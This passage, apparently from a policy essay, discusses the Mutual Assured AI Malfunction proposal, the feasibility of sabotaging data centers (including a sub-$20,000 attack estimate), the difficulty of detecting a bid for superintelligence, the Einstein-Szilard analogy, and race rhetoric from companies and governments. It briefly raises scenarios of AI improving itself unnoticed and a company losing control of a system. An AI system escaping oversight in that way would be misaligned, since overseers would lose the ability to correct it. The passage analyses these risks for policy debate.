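Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a third course in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat of sabotage would discourage states from trying, so restraint would not depend on trust. They also propose keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive in chips and other areas.

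Gladstone's research suggests sabotage is feasible. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a data center, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris also found wide agreement that nobody could hide a superintelligence project's energy use.

Deterrence requires more than the ability to attack. A country has to know which action will bring retaliation, and its rival has to notice that action in time. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly obvious line, since everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but there is no comparable sign that a company has gone from improving a product to seeking dominance. If AI began to improve itself quickly, this might happen inside an existing data center before anyone outside knew. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,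 a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, has written about the changes the proposal would need to meet these conditions. His commentary is among the differing views listed in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

Destroying a data center might also leave the model intact, because developers can store a copy of the weights elsewhere, a point Harris and Harris credit to Hendrycks. An attack would then delay further training without removing a dangerous system. Harris and Harris call the resulting balance between AI powers potentially unstable. A mistaken strike could start a war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

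Even if the threat worked, it would mainly deter governments that knew they were seeking dominance. It would do little to stop a company from losing control of a system by accident.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium could make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first spent only $6,000 on experiments. The project grew large after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Germany never came close to building one. By the time the United States had a bomb, Germany had surrendered, and Szilard was petitioning against using it on Japan without first offering terms.

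The Einstein-Szilard letter shows that people who raise an alarm about a rival may be wrong about the rival and lose control of what follows. Its own influence is hard to establish, since the British report probably did more than Einstein's signature to start the American bomb program. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Szilard wanted the government to support research on a weapon, whereas many people who warn about AI want governments to slow its development.

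Competition over AI would almost certainly have grown without the warnings. China had been trying to catch up in technology for decades, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, before most of the warnings discussed here. The introduction to the White House's AI plan, reproduced in CNAS (2025), gives reasons for wanting to win that don't depend on fearing superintelligence: the leader will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits."

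The warnings may have added a new goal, which is to build a machine that surpasses humans at everything. A country can compete over chips, exports and military software without pursuing that goal. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a race to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted a general technological advantage.

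There is stronger evidence that fear of AI led companies to race than that it led governments to. In a 2015 email that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Altman's reasoning is almost exactly the argument for racing China, with Google in China's place, which suggests that people can reach the argument without national security language.

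By 2025 the companies had also adopted that language. When the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws. Google described a global competition that policy would decide. Werner suspects that such language helps companies avoid unwanted regulation and win government support. That motive is plausible, but a company may also believe what it is saying. Safety advocates used similar language. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, wrote that the United States had a narrow window to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology."

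Other warnings led to restraint, or at least to proposals for it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its own test results, and the government later asked for early access to such models. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes the letter seriously despite doubts about how severe the risks are. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. If a company crossed one, incentives would move its staff and computing power to less risky work, such as new applications. A government worried about China might accept this because it would slow one kind of research without stopping the industry.

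The same warning can also push officials toward both caution and racing. President Trump's order on testing advanced models followed the Mythos warning, but concern for America's lead in AI delayed the order.
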